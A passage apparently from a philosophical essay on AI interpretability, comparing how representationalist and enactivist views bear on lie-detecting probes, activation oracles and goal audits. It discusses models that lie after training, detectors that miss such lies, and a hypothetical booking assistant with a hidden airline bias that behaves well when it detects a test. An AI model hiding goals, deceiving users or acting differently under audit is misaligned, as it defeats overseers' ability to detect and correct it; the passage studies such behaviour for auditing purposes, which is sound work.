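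In a newer method, researchers train a language model, called an activation oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, oracles have uncovered misalignment that a model acquired in fine-tuning. An oracle could in principle name a goal that no researcher had thought of, which an ordinary probe cannot do. But an oracle might also give an answer that is merely plausible for that kind of model, so auditors need to test it on cases where the plausible answer is wrong. In March 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and two colleagues published an assessment titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

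### If no inner state is a belief

Lie detectors for models could still work even if Hutto and Myin are right that no state inside a network is true or false. A racing pulse may be a sign that someone is lying, although nobody thinks the pulse stores a sentence. A pattern of activations could likewise be a reliable sign that a model is about to mislead someone, which is all the weak hope requires.

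If anti-representationalists are right, the strong hope of reading a model's beliefs from its internals would need rethinking. On their view, "the model believes that p" is at best a description of the whole system in its setting, summarizing what the model writes, does and corrects in many situations, given its instructions and tools. No single pattern of activations could make that description true, so a probe could provide evidence for it but could not confirm it alone.

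An experiment that Chalmers discusses gives this picture some support. Researchers altered a middle layer of an older language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If the researchers had replaced a stored sentence that the model uses whenever the tower comes up, the change should have appeared in both directions. They seem instead to have changed some of the model's dispositions and left others alone. A representationalist can reply that the edit reached only part of what the model stores, or that people's beliefs are patchy too.

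### What each position advises

Representationalists, deflationists and anti-representationalists should mostly agree on how to validate a probe. Researchers should include cases in which truth differs from common opinion, likelihood and obedience, test the probe on new subjects, and intervene to see whether the model uses what the probe reads. The 100 contested statements show that the opinion probe doesn't track truth, whether or not any of the model's states has content.

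The positions differ when two labels still fit equally well after all these tests. A representationalist should decide between "true" and "widely believed" by looking at how training shaped the state and how the model later uses it, while Egan would pick whichever label suits the researcher's purpose. An enactivist would leave out the label and report a prediction, such as that the model contradicts its usual answer nine times out of ten when the reading is high. Auditors with any of these views could usefully add such a prediction to their reports, since others can check it.

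When conditions change, a representationalist has more reason than an enactivist to keep trusting a well-tested probe. If a model relies on one state to track truth in many tasks, it will probably rely on the same state in the next one, so it makes sense to check that the model still uses that state. An enactivist would expect less to carry over, because new tools, instructions or training change the system whose tendencies the probe measured. They would therefore recalibrate the probe after each change. The results on trained lies favour caution, but they also show that recalibration can fail. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for each model using instructed lies, and the detectors still missed many of the trained ones. All three positions should therefore advise testing a probe on the kind of deception it is meant to catch, although researchers have no real examples from highly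 capable models with harmful goals of their own.

Representationalists and enactivists differ most in their advice on how to detect goals. Suppose a company wants its assistant to book the cheapest flights, and an auditor suspects that it favours one airline. A representationalist would look for an internal state that stands for a booking with that airline, ideally one that is active before any flights appear, and would edit it to see whether the bookings change. An enactivist would look for a pattern in the assistant's behaviour. The auditor could raise the airline's prices or block its website, and see whether the assistant still finds a way to book with it.

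Neither method is enough alone. An assistant that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass the enactivist's audit, so an enactivist also has a reason to look inside it for activity that regularly precedes a biased booking. A representationalist also needs to test the assistant with obstacles, because a state that stands for the airline might only be a thought about it. The state is a goal only if it keeps steering the assistant towards the booking when circumstances change. Both would therefore run much the same audit. If it confirmed the suspected bias, the representationalist might report which state encodes the goal, and the enactivist might report that the assistant, with these tools and instructions, tends to end up booking with that airline.
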